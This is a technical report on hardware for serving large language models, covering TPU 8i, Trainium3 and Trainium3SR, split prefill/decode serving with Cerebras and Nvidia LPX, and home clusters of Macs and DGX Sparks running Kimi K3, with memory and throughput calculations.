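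Boardfly helps small slices much less, because their paths are already short. In a torus of 64 chips, no path is longer than six hops, and a copy of Kimi K3 on eight chips would have even shorter paths. Boardfly is more useful to a provider that spreads one copy over hundreds of chips to serve many users. Each of K3's 896 experts per layer could then have its own chip, which would leave almost all of the memory for KV caches. A GB300 rack also lets a provider spread a copy over many chips, but only up to 72.

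The 8i also has a circuit beside its network links that adds up partial results from different chips. Earlier TPUs had to move this data to the main part of the chip first. Google says the circuit cuts the delay within the chip to as little as a fifth, which also helps tensor parallelism.

### Why the 8i is still an HBM machine

Each TPU 8i has 384 megabytes of SRAM, three times as much as Ironwood and close to the 500 megabytes on Nvidia's LP30. But the LP30 keeps weights in its SRAM, while the 8i keeps them in HBM and reads them again for every token. Together, the 1,024 active chips in an 8i pod have about 393 gigabytes of SRAM, a quarter of what Kimi K3's weights need, so holding all of them in SRAM would take more than 4,000 chips, or four pods.

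Google sized the SRAM with the KV cache in mind. Vahdat writes that its capacity matches the cache needs of reasoning models in large-scale use and keeps a model's "active working set entirely on-chip". That working set can't include the weights of a model like Kimi K3, which uses about 135 gigabytes of weights for each token.

The benefit of keeping even the cache in SRAM depends on the size of the slice. A K3 request with 100,000 tokens needs about 3.1 gigabytes of cache, which would fill the SRAM of eight 8i chips. Keeping it there would save little time, because the chips would still have to read more than 40 times as much data in weights. With dozens of users, the caches would make up a much larger share of the data read, but they would no longer fit in the SRAM of eight chips. A slice of several hundred chips should gain more, because it has more SRAM in total and each chip has fewer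 weights to read.

### Who can get TPUs, and where

For most of their history, TPUs ran only in Google's data centers, and outsiders could only rent them. In spring 2026, an analyst in TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency* described them as mostly for Google's own use, with some use by Anthropic.

Anthropic is the best-known outside user. Vahdat and Lohmeyer wrote in *Announcing Ironwood TPUs General Availability and new Axion VMs* (2025) that Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on TPUs. In October 2025, Anthropic announced that it would expand its use to as many as a million TPUs, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars that would bring well over a gigawatt of capacity online in 2026. In December, Broadcom, which helps Google design and build the chips, said that Anthropic had also ordered $21 billion worth of Ironwood racks.

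Google began delivering TPUs to customers' own data centers in the second quarter of 2026. *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not name the buyers or describe the terms. Alphabet had booked little revenue from these orders by July and expected more in 2027. Chief executive Sundar Pichai said that Google's own needs for developing frontier models came first, so outside sales depend partly on how many chips Google can spare.

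Sales grew quickly after that. By late October, they were "a meaningful contributor" to Google Cloud's revenue growth, according to *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026). Google had also agreed to offer TPUs through Oracle and Crux AI, an infrastructure company. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, counted more than 100 significant TPU customers, though most presumably rent the chips rather than buy them. In November, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) put the number at nearly 100, including AI developers, trading firms, retailers and universities. Tom's Hardware reports that Meta also recently moved to TPUs.

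A buyer can't order just one chip or card. Kurian describes a TPU system as a complete package of hardware, system software, compilers and optical networking. Ironwood and the eighth generation also need liquid cooling, so they can't run in an ordinary server room. Six or eight chips might be enough for one copy of a large model, but a customer who wants them on site needs a suitable building and Google's agreement to sell.

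The other new version, the TPU 8tx, could make it easier to place frontier models in other organizations' buildings. Google intends it for governments and regulated companies that want to run such models on sensitive data. Dotson reports that its hardware has a secure area that isolates the customer's data and the model's weights while the model runs. If this works as intended, developers could let customers run proprietary models on site with less risk of someone copying the weights.

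## Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia: an inference chip overtaken by a training chip

Amazon also designs its own AI chips and rents them out through its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Annapurna Labs, a chip company Amazon bought in 2015, developed Inferentia for running models (inference) and Trainium for training them. Trainium now does both, and Anthropic runs its Claude models on very large numbers of these chips. Inferentia has too little memory for models of that kind.

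### Why Inferentia fell behind

The first Inferentia chip came out in 2019, when most models that companies ran could fit on a single chip. Inferentia2 followed in 2023, with 32 gigabytes of HBM and a bandwidth of 0.8 terabytes per second. The largest Inferentia2 server has 12 chips and 384 gigabytes of memory. Its chips form a ring, so each one connects directly to only two others.

AWS advertised this server for models with up to 175 billion weights, the size of OpenAI's GPT-3. At 16 bits per weight, a model that size takes up 350 gigabytes, which leaves 34 gigabytes for all the users' KV caches. If the model uses all its weights for every token, the speed formula gives a limit of 28 tokens per second for one user.

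Models soon became too large for one server. DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, takes up about 670 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight and would need two servers. Kimi K3's weights would fill 49 chips across five servers. Each server's network connection carries about 12.5 gigabytes per second, so only pipeline parallelism would be practical between servers.

The first Trainium chip, from 2022, has the same processor cores and amount of memory as Inferentia2. The main difference is that each Trainium chip connects to four neighbors, with four times the total link bandwidth, because training splits a model across many chips that constantly exchange results. Once language models no longer fit on a few chips, running them also required many chips with fast links. Amazon then put its larger memories and faster links into Trainium.

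Trainium's software also suited inference better than training, despite the chip's name. Chen and Patel (2026) explain in *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* that researchers who train models keep trying new designs, which may need functions that Trainium's software lacked. A company that serves a finished model can write code for that one design and use it for months.

AWS's software still supports Inferentia, but Amazon seems to have stopped developing the line. No Inferentia3 has appeared, and Amazon even named the chip it introduced in December 2026 purely for generating text Trainium. Inferentia2 can still hold smaller models, such as Llama 3 70B, which fits on five chips at 16 bits.

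### From Trainium2 to Trainium3

| | Inferentia2 | Trainium2 | Trainium3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| HBM per chip | 32 GB | 96 GB | 144 GB |
| HBM bandwidth per chip | 0.8 TB/s | 2.9 TB/s | 4.9 TB/s |
| Most chips with fast links | 12 | 64 | 144 |
| HBM in that group | 0.4 TB | 6.1 TB | 20.7 TB |

AWS calls the groups of 64 and 144 chips UltraServers. The largest Trainium3 UltraServer has exactly as much memory as Nvidia's GB300 rack, because it has twice as many chips with half the memory each. Its combined bandwidth is about 20 percent higher, at 706 terabytes per second according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers*.

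Patel, Nishball and Chu (2025), in *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive*, also describe a smaller, air-cooled Trainium3 system with 64 chips in two racks, which would have 9.2 terabytes of memory. They expected Amazon to build mostly this system in 2026. The 144-chip system also takes up two racks but needs liquid cooling.

Kimi K3's weights fit on 11 Trainium3 chips. Sixteen Trainium3 chips have the same 2.3 terabytes of memory as a server with eight B300s, and their bandwidth would allow up to 580 tokens per second for one user, compared with 470 on the B300s. In practice, sixteen chips lose more time exchanging results than eight do. A 16-chip Trainium2 server has 1,536 gigabytes of memory, which is slightly too little for K3. Eight B200s or eight Ironwood TPUs also have slightly too little.

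Much of Trainium3's extra bandwidth comes from faster memory chips. Trainium2 used Samsung HBM that ran at 5.7 gigabits per second on each connection. Patel and colleagues report that Amazon switched to SK Hynix and Micron for Trainium3 and reached 9.6 gigabits per second.

Trainium3 performs 2.5 quadrillion operations per second at 8 bits and no more at 4 bits, about a sixth of what a B300 delivers at 4 bits. But it has half the B300's memory and 60 percent of its bandwidth. Its balance point is therefore about 510 operations per byte, while the B300's is about 1,900 at 4 bits. The two chips are much closer at 8 bits. Trainium3's lower computing power slows decode only slightly, so the difference should show mainly in prefill.

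### Switches in place of a torus

Trainium2 chips connect directly to one another, like most of Google's TPUs. Sixteen chips form a 4 by 4 grid with its opposite edges joined, and an UltraServer links four of these grids into a 4 by 4 by 4 torus, the same shape as a rack of TPU v4 chips.

Forwarding data between distant chips uses much of such a network's bandwidth. In a torus of this size, the average message crosses about three links. When every chip sends data to every other, as in a mixture-of-experts model, about two thirds of the traffic on the links is data that chips are forwarding for others.

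With Trainium3, Amazon put switches in the middle of each rack to carry data between the chips, which avoids most of the forwarding. Patel and colleagues compare the layout to a two-rack version of Nvidia's GB200 system, and say Amazon chose it because it makes large mixture-of-experts models faster and cheaper to run. Each chip can send about 1.2 terabytes per second, twice as much as Trainium2 and a third more than a Blackwell GPU can over NVLink. Amazon's *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* (2025) also claims a quarter of the delay.

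Google dealt with the same problem by giving its TPU 8i a network with shorter paths, while Amazon moved closer to Nvidia's design. Amazon planned to start with small switches based on PCIe, the standard connection between parts of a server, rather than wait for the best ones. It would later move to larger switches and then to UALink, a newer standard for linking accelerators. Some racks have a spare switch tray, so technicians can replace a faulty tray while the chips keep working. On Nvidia's racks, operators first have to move all the work elsewhere.

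### Trainium3 against the GB300

SemiAnalysis added Trainium3 to its InferenceX benchmark in November 2026. Chen and colleagues ran AgentX's coding sessions on the air-cooled 64-chip machine, using vLLM and apparently Z.ai's GLM-5.3 model. The earlier GLM-5 would fit on six Trainium3 chips at 8 bits, so one copy of the model may have used only a small part of the machine.

The comparison uses each system's output per dollar of total cost of ownership, which includes buying and running the hardware. At every speed per user, Trainium3 produced more per dollar than the GB300 and every other accelerator in the test except Vera Rubin. Its weak point was the wait before the first token of an answer, which Chen and colleagues say still needs work. That wait depends mainly on prefill, which could be expected to be slower on a chip with less computing power.

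The result is good partly because Trainium3 comes close to its full memory bandwidth even when it reads small pieces of data. Chen and colleagues found that Nvidia's GPUs can't do this. A separate unit on each chip prepares the transfers, so data keeps arriving while the arithmetic circuits work.

The other reason is that Amazon makes its chips cheaply. It buys many components itself and leaves its design partners little profit. According to Patel and colleagues, Nvidia's prices include a gross margin of around 75 percent, which raises a GB300's cost of ownership, while Trainium3's cost to Amazon includes no comparable markup. Customers who rent the chips pay whatever AWS charges and may see much less of the advantage, so the benchmark is weaker evidence that they can run models cheaply than that Amazon can.

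### Trainium3SR: a second chip for decode

On December 1, 2026, at re:Invent, Amazon announced a faster inference system that combines Trainium3 with a new SRAM chip. Trainium3 does the prefill and the new chip does the decode (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*). Amazon calls the system Trainium3SR, but some accounts use that name for the SRAM chip alone. The two chips share one fast network and one set of software, according to Dolejš in *Amazon představil Trainium3SR*. AWS also pairs Trainium with Cerebras's wafers, splitting prefill and decode in the same way.

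Amazon demonstrated the system with Ergo, a model whose weights it released at the same conference. Ergo generates about 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 with the SRAM chips. Cerebras ran Kimi K2.6, a model of similar total size, at 981 tokens per second on its older machines. The comparison somewhat favors Amazon, because 2,200 is a peak speed that the company chose to advertise.

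*The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) lists 1.1 trillion weights for Ergo, with 55 billion active for each token. At 4 bits with scale factors, generating one token means reading about 29 gigabytes, so 2,200 tokens per second would require 64 terabytes per second. Thirteen Trainium3 chips have that much HBM bandwidth, but the delay before HBM starts to deliver data would keep them far below 2,200 tokens per second in practice, as it does with GPUs serving a single user.

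Amazon has not disclosed how much SRAM the new chip has or how many chips serve Ergo, but the model's size gives a rough minimum for the number of chips. At 4 bits, Ergo's weights take up about 580 gigabytes, which fits on five Trainium3 chips. A full-sized chip made of nothing but SRAM would hold about 4 gigabytes, so keeping all the weights in SRAM would take at least 145 chips. The real number would probably be several hundred, since a chip also needs room for arithmetic circuits. With chips like Nvidia's LP30, it would be almost 1,200. Amazon could use far fewer chips only if it leaves some of the weights in HBM.

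Trainium3SR adds an SRAM machine to an HBM machine, which makes large models faster to run but no easier to hold. AWS currently offers the system only as a limited preview and expects to add capacity over the next few months. It also plans to adapt more models to the system, including its partners' models, and to offer them through Bedrock, its service for renting access to models.

### What Trainium4 would add

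Amazon plans to launch Trainium4 in 2027. Patel and colleagues expected it to have eight stacks of HBM, with twice the capacity and four times the bandwidth of Trainium3. That would give it 288 gigabytes of memory and about 20 terabytes per second of bandwidth, roughly the same as Nvidia's Rubin. Kimi K3's weights would fit on six of these chips.

Amazon first promised that Trainium4 would have at least six times the computing power of Trainium3. At re:Invent, it raised the target to ten times, according to 界面新闻's *亚马逊推出Trainium3SR芯片，加速AI推理，Trainium4算力目标提升至10倍* (2026). This would move Trainium's balance point much closer to that of Nvidia's GPUs and should reduce the delay before the first token.

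Trainium4 will also have circuits for trellis coding, a new kind of compression. Ordinary rounding replaces each number with the nearest of a fixed set of values. With trellis coding, the values available for one number depend on the bits chosen for the numbers before it, so the same number of bits can describe a series more accurately. Trainium's chief architect says the method reaches 98 percent of the theoretical limit on precision (Diamant, 2026, *AWS Trainium4 delivers the full value of 4-bit AI*).

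The effect on the KV cache may matter most for chip counts. Dolejš reports that the cache shrank by a factor of 3.5 in Amazon's internal tests, with no loss in the model's quality. If Amazon was comparing with 16-bit storage, each number in the smaller cache took about 4.6 bits. The 2.7 gigabytes that Kimi K3 stores for the tokens of a 100,000-token request would shrink to about 0.8 gigabytes. One group of chips could then serve more users, but the weights would still set the minimum number of chips.

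Amazon is also designing Trainium4 to work with NVLink Fusion, a version of Nvidia's links that other companies' chips can use. AWS could then put Trainium and GPU servers into the same type of rack. Patel and colleagues expected a separate version with UALink, and thought the NVLink version might come later.

### Anthropic's million chips

Anthropic is by far the most important user of Trainium. Project Rainier, a group of AWS data centers for the company, has about a million Trainium2 chips, which run Claude models for customers. The chips have about 96 petabytes of HBM in total. Chen and Patel say that Anthropic also uses Trainium3 for serving customers and for the part of training in which a model generates large numbers of trial answers.

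Amazon put most Trainium2 chips into 64-chip UltraServers because, according to Patel and colleagues, Anthropic's models needed more than the 16 closely linked chips in a smaller server. If Musk is right that Opus has 5 trillion weights, they would take up 5 terabytes at 8 bits each, which is more than three 16-chip servers can hold but would fit in one UltraServer. A million chips would make about 15,600 UltraServers.

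Anthropic plans to use many more Trainium chips. *Amazon Says It Will Start Selling Its AI Chips to Other Companies* (Ehsan, 2026) cites reports that Anthropic pledged to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years, for up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium capacity. That is more than six times the power in OpenAI's initial agreement with Cerebras. Anthropic also uses Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, so its models already run on three very different kinds of hardware.

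Anthropic did a lot of work to get this far on Trainium, writing its own serving program and low-level code for the chips. Other users now have an easier start because Amazon has released software that runs programs written in PyTorch, the most common AI programming framework, without changes. Chen and Patel liked using it but ran into several bugs, and judged it far less mature than Nvidia's software.

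### Renting now, buying from late 2027

Trainium is still mainly a rental product. On October 29, 2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company would start selling chips to others in late 2027. Ehsan notes that Amazon did not name a buyer, price, volume or chip generation. Xie and colleagues expect Amazon to sell Trainium3. In December 2025, Amazon had already moved Annapurna from AWS to a division that reports directly to Jassy, so the chip designers now have a reason to look for customers besides Amazon's own cloud.

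Trainium chips can already run outside Amazon's data centers. Since December 2025, AWS has offered to install Trainium and Nvidia hardware in a customer's own building under the name AI Factories. The customer provides the space and electricity, while AWS runs and controls the equipment. This suits governments and companies that have to keep their data on site. A customer that bought the chips would presumably control them itself, depending on terms that Amazon hasn't published.

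Sales may stay small for some time. Jassy said that renting out a chip for five or six years earns more than selling it, and that all makers of advanced chips depend on one manufacturer, which gives each a limited allocation. AWS has $578 billion in unfilled orders, and selling chips leaves it with fewer to fill them. Amazon will review how many chips to sell "probably every year", so a buyer can't be sure of getting more later.

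For those who do get them, the air-cooled Trainium3 system could be easier to place than Google's current TPUs or Nvidia's large racks, which all need liquid cooling. Its two racks have almost six times the memory needed to hold Kimi K3's weights. The building must still power 64 accelerators and remove their heat with air, which most office server rooms can't do.

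## Systems that split one model between two kinds of chip

Amazon's Trainium3SR runs each request on both an HBM machine and an SRAM machine. The industry calls this "disaggregated inference", but a simpler name is "split serving".

Separating prefill from decode helps even when all the chips are the same, because a batch of long new prompts would otherwise delay answers that other users are already reading. GeekRadar's *NVIDIA and Cerebras split an AI answer between two machines* (2026) cites DistServe, a 2024 study in which the separation helped a service meet its targets for both the wait before an answer starts and the speed at which the rest is generated. With two kinds of hardware, each stage can also run on chips that suit it.

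Nvidia describes three ways to divide a model between its Vera Rubin GPU racks and its Groq 3 LPX racks. They need very different amounts of SRAM:

| | Prefill and decode | Attention and feed-forward | Draft and check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in HBM | Whole model | Whole model | Whole model |
| Weights in SRAM | Whole model | Feed-forward layers | Small draft model |
| KV cache during decode | In SRAM | In HBM | Each machine keeps its own |
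| What crosses the link | The KV cache, once per turn | Intermediate results, for every token | Proposed tokens and corrections |

Suppose that a coding agent sends Kimi K3 a prompt of 100,000 tokens and gets back an answer of 5,000.

### One machine reads the prompt, another writes the answer

The GPUs process all 100,000 tokens at once and build the KV cache, which takes up about 3.1 gigabytes. They send the cache to the SRAM machine, which generates the whole answer alone. When the agent sends its next request, the GPUs process the new text and transfer the cache again.

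Both machines run the entire model, so each needs a full copy of the weights. The SRAM machine must also hold the caches of all the users whose answers it is generating. This arrangement therefore adds a second copy of the weights and barely reduces the SRAM needed.

The handover can be quick. If eight GPUs each send 50 gigabytes per second, a 3.1-gigabyte cache takes about 8 milliseconds to send, while generating a 5,000-token answer takes five seconds even at 1,000 tokens per second. Older models have much larger caches. Llama 3 70B's would be about 33 gigabytes for the same prompt and would take about 80 milliseconds to send. GeekRadar notes that a congested link or a busy decode machine can use up some of the time saved.

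### GPUs do attention, SRAM chips do the rest

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. The attention part uses information from earlier text by reading the KV cache, and the feed-forward part processes each token by itself. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts are in the feed-forward part.

The GPUs again process the prompt, but this time they keep the cache. To generate a token, they compute attention for one layer and send the result, a list of several thousand numbers, to the SRAM chips. The SRAM chips run the chosen experts and send back a similar list, and the GPUs go on to the next layer. Nvidia says this loop repeats for every token, with its Dynamo software coordinating the exchange.

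Each exchange is small, but there are many. Kimi K3 has 93 layers, so each token could cross the link 186 times, twice per layer. Xie and colleagues put the delay through the CS-4's network switches at 3 microseconds. With that delay, the crossings would take about 0.56 milliseconds per token, which would limit the speed to about 1,800 tokens per second even if computation took no time.

Nvidia's more recent description has only one exchange for each full-attention layer. This suggests that the SRAM chips would also handle the layers with other kinds of attention, whose caches stay small. Kimi K3 has 24 full-attention layers, so its exchanges would take about 0.14 milliseconds in total. Amazon's Ergo would also need fewer exchanges, because only a quarter of its layers use full attention, according to Xie and colleagues.

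This arrangement saves SRAM on a large model because the big caches stay in HBM. At 8 bits per weight, the 2-trillion-weight model takes up 16 LPX racks and leaves 48 gigabytes of their SRAM free. If its cache grew as slowly as Kimi K3's, a request of 400,000 tokens would take about 11 gigabytes, so only four would fit. A Vera Rubin rack holding the same weights has 18 terabytes left, enough for about 1,600 such requests.

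The same approach could help Cerebras, which says its new CS-4 supports it. Handling 256 requests at once with DeepSeek V4 Pro takes about 20 more wafers than the minimum, mostly to hold caches. Moving the caches to GPUs could eliminate the need for most of these extra wafers, saving up to about $10 million by Xie and colleagues' cost estimate.

The weights are much harder to move. Nearly 98 percent of Kimi K3's weights are in its experts, and all of the experts have to stay in SRAM, even though each layer has 56 times as many as it uses for any one token. In Chieng's 59-wafer layout for K3, moving the caches elsewhere would still leave 47 wafers, because each wafer can hold only two layers. The GPUs also need the experts for prefill, so the system still holds almost the whole model twice.

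### A small model drafts, a large one checks

Speculative decoding can also run across two machines. The SRAM chips run the draft model, and the GPUs run Kimi K3, which checks the proposed tokens and returns corrections. Both models have to process the 100,000-token prompt, and each keeps its own cache. Only the tokens and corrections cross the link, a few bytes at a time.

The SRAM then has to hold only the small draft model and its cache. Most draft models are much smaller than Gemma 4 31B, which would need 62 of Nvidia's LP30 chips at 8 bits, about a quarter of an LPX rack.

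But the large model still has to read its weights from HBM on every pass. On eight B300s, Kimi K3 runs at about 111 passes per second, so the vLLM team's result of 331 tokens per second with speculative decoding implies about three tokens per pass. To reach 1,000 tokens per second at the same pass rate, K3 would have to accept nine tokens per pass, and a faster chip doesn't make the draft model's guesses more accurate. Checking nine tokens may also involve up to 144 experts in each layer instead of 16, which would slow each pass. Rubin's higher bandwidth would help, but the GPUs would still limit the system's speed.

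*Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026) ranks the three arrangements by speed for one user, with drafting the slowest and separate prefill and decode the fastest. Cerebras sells the arrangement ranked fastest, but the order is plausible because decode waits less for HBM when more of its work runs from SRAM.

### Vera Rubin with Groq 3 LPX

The companies' claims for these systems have very different baselines:

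| System | Claimed gain | Compared with | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin and LPX | Up to 35 times the output per megawatt at 400 tokens per second per user | GB200 NVL72 | Projection for a 2-trillion-weight model |
| Trainium and CS-3 | 5 times the fast-token capacity in the same footprint | Unsplit system | Expectation |
| AMD GPUs and CS-3 | 5 times the output per megawatt | CS-3 alone | Measured on GPT-OSS-120B |
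| GB300 and CS-3 | "Greater throughput per megawatt" | Not stated | No figure published |

Nvidia's 35-fold gain applies to a mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion weights and 400,000 tokens of input. Part of the gain comes from newer GPUs, because the GB200 rack in the comparison is two steps behind Vera Rubin. The comparison speed of 400 tokens per second per user also favors the newer system. Xie and colleagues expect Blackwell GPUs, the generation that includes the GB200, to reach at most about 200 tokens per second per user on frontier models, so almost any faster machine will look many times better at 400.

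Nvidia's revenue projections give a better idea of what LPX itself adds. Nvidia projects that Vera Rubin alone could bring in up to 5 times as much revenue per megawatt as the GB200 rack, and up to 10 times as much with LPX. By this measure, LPX roughly doubles revenue per megawatt, but only if customers pay the high prices that Nvidia assumes for fast answers.

These numbers are still projections. Nvidia's later chart for the combined system is also a projection, based on a hypothetical version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B enlarged to 2 trillion weights.

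### Trainium with Cerebras

On March 13, 2026, Amazon (2026) announced a service in which Trainium servers handle prefill and Cerebras CS-3s handle decode, connected by Amazon's own network. It would run in AWS data centers, be available only through Bedrock, and launch within "the next couple of months". The same day, Cerebras (2026) promised five times as much capacity for fast tokens from the same hardware. Two weeks later, Cerebras' *The GPU Is Being Split in Half* (2026) described that increase as something the company expected, so the figure was not a test result.

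The service appears to be late. In mid-November, eight months after the announcement, Talpade still listed AWS as an early-access partner for the split system, along with smaller companies such as Fireworks AI. AWS had the technology by then but had probably not made it generally available to customers.

Amazon may also need Cerebras less than it did in March because it now has its own SRAM chip for decode. Still, there are signs that the partnership is continuing. The CS-4 has a replaceable network module, which Xie and colleagues think Cerebras designed with AWS in mind, since AWS would like to connect the wafers through its own network cards.

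### Cerebras with AMD and Nvidia GPUs

The only measured gain in the table comes from Cerebras's own cloud service. On November 14, Cerebras moved the prefill for GPT-OSS-120B from CS-3s to AMD GPUs while customers were using the model. Talpade reports that output per megawatt rose fivefold and answers came as fast as before.

A gain of that size makes sense because wafers are inefficient at prefill. A CS-3 can do about as many operations per second as one B300 (counting 16-bit operations for the wafer and 4-bit operations for the GPU) but draws more than ten times the power. If the wafers were equally busy before and after the change, they must have been spending at least 80 percent of their time on prefill before it.

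The comparison is with CS-3s that do all the work themselves, so it doesn't show how the combination compares with GPUs alone. The model is also small. Its weights take up about 60 gigabytes at 4 bits and fit on two wafers, so the test didn't involve sending parts of the same cache to dozens of wafers. Cerebras still plans to use split serving across hundreds of megawatts by the end of 2027.

On December 1, Cerebras and Nvidia announced a similar system that uses GB300 racks for prefill and CS-3s for decode. Nvidia's Dynamo routes each request. Cerebras's KVPortal software runs on the GPUs and writes the cache directly into the CS-3's memory over Ethernet. Nvidia says installation in customers' data centers has begun and the system will reach Cerebras's cloud before the end of the year. In 2027, the companies plan to combine Vera Rubin racks with the CS-4 and CS-5.

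Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026) points out that neither company has published the combined system's speed, a customer's name or the number of wafers per GPU rack. GeekRadar warns that the fivefold gain is for the AMD system and may not carry over to the Nvidia one. The deal has Nvidia working with a competitor of its own LPX racks, but every installation also includes a rack of Nvidia GPUs.

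### A ratio fixed at purchase

Xie and colleagues object that a buyer of such a system has to decide when ordering how to divide the hardware between prefill and decode. The machines will then run for five years or more. An operator with only GPUs or TPUs can move chips between the two stages whenever demand changes.

The demand for prefill and decode has already changed a lot. Reasoning models made answers much longer, which increased decode work. Coding agents then let systems reuse most of the prompt from the cache, which reduced prefill work. The median turn in the Kimi K3 coding sessions has 142,000 input tokens. A machine that can take 95 percent of them from its cache has to process about 7,000, while one that has lost the cache has to process them all. The need for prefill hardware can therefore vary about 20-fold even when answers stay the same length.

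Nvidia replies that operators can reassign any GPUs they don't need for incoming prompts to training models or serving slower requests. That works for the GPUs, which usually have other work waiting, but a wafer has fewer uses. When demand for fast answers falls, the wafer can process its own prompts, at about a fifth of the efficiency if Cerebras's measurement is typical. Spare GPUs can generate more text when that demand rises, but not at the speed customers pay extra for.

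Cerebras made a similar concession in March. It recommended split serving for large, stable workloads, but said that most customers have a mix of workloads, for which the unsplit system is still ideal. It expected them to want both.

### The smallest complete installation

Split serving can considerably reduce the hardware a large provider needs if, for example, one copy of a model on wafers plus some GPUs can replace five copies on wafers. But the provider still has to buy that one copy, and the decode machine needs about as many wafers for it as before.

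Lenovo rates its GB300 rack at 135 kilowatts, and Cerebras rates a rack with two CS-3s at 55, according to Voltgrid News. Together, the two racks would draw 190 kilowatts and could run a model the size of GPT-OSS-120B. Kimi K3 would still need 59 wafers, which draw about 1.5 megawatts. The GB300 rack would add almost 10% to that.

Running attention on the GPUs reduces the SRAM needed, but a model with 2 trillion weights would still need about 16 LPX racks as well as the GPUs. Drafting needs the least extra equipment. One LPX rack could hold the draft model, and a single server with eight B300s could hold Kimi K3, although Nvidia presents LPX for use with whole Vera Rubin racks.

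In all of these systems, the GPUs or Trainium chips hold the whole model and could generate the answers on their own, but more slowly, so running one copy of the model doesn't require the SRAM machine.

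## Machines small enough for an office

The smallest machines that can run a large model keep its weights in ordinary DRAM, which is cheaper than HBM but much slower. The model fits, but it generates text slowly and for very few people at a time.

### Desktops that share one pool of memory

A graphics card normally has its own memory, which is too small for a large model. Apple's Mac Studio and Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI work, instead have one pool of memory that the processor and the GPU share. The Spark has up to 128 gigabytes, and the 2025 M3 Ultra version of the Mac Studio has up to 512. Software developer Simon Willison gives the memory bandwidth as 273 gigabytes per second for the Spark and 819 for the Mac. The Mac therefore reads its memory at about a tenth of a B300's speed.

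The Spark has about four times the Mac's computing power, so Exo, which makes software for linking such machines, had it do the prefill in a small version of split serving. The Spark sent the KV cache over ordinary Ethernet to the Mac, which did the decode.

A model with a trillion weights needs several of these computers. *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio* (Geerling, 2025) describes four linked Mac Studios with 1.5 terabytes of memory in total. Together they cost just under $40,000, and each drew less than 250 watts. They ran Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-weight predecessor of K3 that takes up more than 600 gigabytes. AppleInsider reports speeds of 21.6 tokens per second on two Macs and 28.3 on four. Doubling the bandwidth raised the speed by only 31 percent, probably because the machines spent much of their time exchanging results.

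A new macOS feature had just cut the delay between machines from 300 microseconds to less than 50. Kimi K3 requires about 190 exchanges per token under tensor parallelism, so a 300-microsecond delay would add 57 milliseconds per token. That alone would limit the speed to under 18 tokens per second. At 50 microseconds, the exchanges would add less than 10 milliseconds per token.

Hobbyists have since run K3 itself. MindStudio's *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally on a 4-Mac Studio Cluster* describes a test by Alex Ziskind, who reviews AI hardware. He used four Macs with 512 gigabytes of memory each and a version of K3 that keeps all the experts and takes up 817 gigabytes, or about 2.3 bits per weight. The cluster generated 14.7 tokens per second and took about four hours to build a web application. A cloud service with other models did the same job in 15 minutes.

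### Kimi K3 on 16 DGX Sparks

ciprianveg, a user of Nvidia's developer forum, ran K3 at home at its original 4-bit precision by combining eight DGX Sparks with eight that belonged to a brother. Together the machines have 2 terabytes of memory, enough for the weights and a context of 500,000 tokens. In the thread *Full Kimi K3 running on 16x GB10 cluster*, ciprianveg reports 21 tokens per second for one user with a short context, 13 with 60,000 tokens and 11 with 120,000.

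The 16 machines have a combined bandwidth of about 4.4 terabytes per second, which limits K3 to about 32 tokens per second by the speed formula. The cluster runs slower than that, even with speculative decoding. One reason may be its network, which at the time gave each machine 100 gigabits per second. A larger switch would have cost up to $10,000, and ciprianveg considered it too loud for a home.

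An early test also showed 21 tokens per second, but this was misleading because the model had been repeating itself, and repeated text is easy for the draft model to predict. In real coding work the speed was about 15 tokens per second, and it fell to 8 or 9 at 64,000 tokens. At first ciprianveg called the cluster too slow for coding agents, but after more work on the software wrote that it was starting to be usable.

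The median turn in the AgentX coding sessions, with 142,000 tokens of input and a 444-token answer, illustrates what "usable" means. If the cluster has 95 percent of the input in its cache, it needs about 11 seconds to read the rest and 40 to write the answer, so a session of 65 turns would take nearly an hour. Whenever the cluster loses its cache, it has to read everything again, which takes almost three minutes for 120,000 tokens.

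A commenter in the same thread said the cluster draws a little over 2,000 watts, which two ordinary American household circuits can supply. In July 2026, a user in the forum on Moonshot AI's model page put the price of 16 Sparks at a little over $100,000. An eight-GPU B300 server costs about five times as much, but it is at least five times as fast for one user and can serve several users at once.

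Smaller models run faster, which leaves more speed for users to share. In *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B-int4-AutoRound*, another thread on Nvidia's forum, four Sparks ran a 397-billion-weight model at 4 bits. One user got 37 tokens per second, and four users got 94 in total. The four GPUs drew 134 watts, not counting the rest of the machines.

### Why mixture-of-experts models suffer less

These results would be impossible with dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Two M3 Ultra Macs have a combined bandwidth of about 1,640 gigabytes per second. Llama-405B is dense and takes up about 203 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the two Macs could generate at most:

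1,640 ÷ 203 ≈ 8 tokens per second

Kimi K2 has two and a half times as many weights, but only 32 billion are active for each token. If all of them are stored at 4 bits, they take up 16 gigabytes:

1,640 ÷ 16 ≈ 100 tokens per second

Geerling's test reached 21.6 tokens per second, far below this limit but well over twice the theoretical limit for a dense model less than half the size. If K3 were dense, the 16 Sparks could generate fewer than three tokens per second.

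The advantage shrinks as more people use the machine, because their tokens use different experts. Of the 135 gigabytes K3 reads per token, about 110 are weights that every token uses, and about 25 are experts. Eight users can share one reading of the 110 gigabytes, but their experts may total up to 200 gigabytes. In that case, each step takes more than twice as long as for one user, and total output is about 3.5 times one user's instead of eight times, even before counting the users' KV caches.

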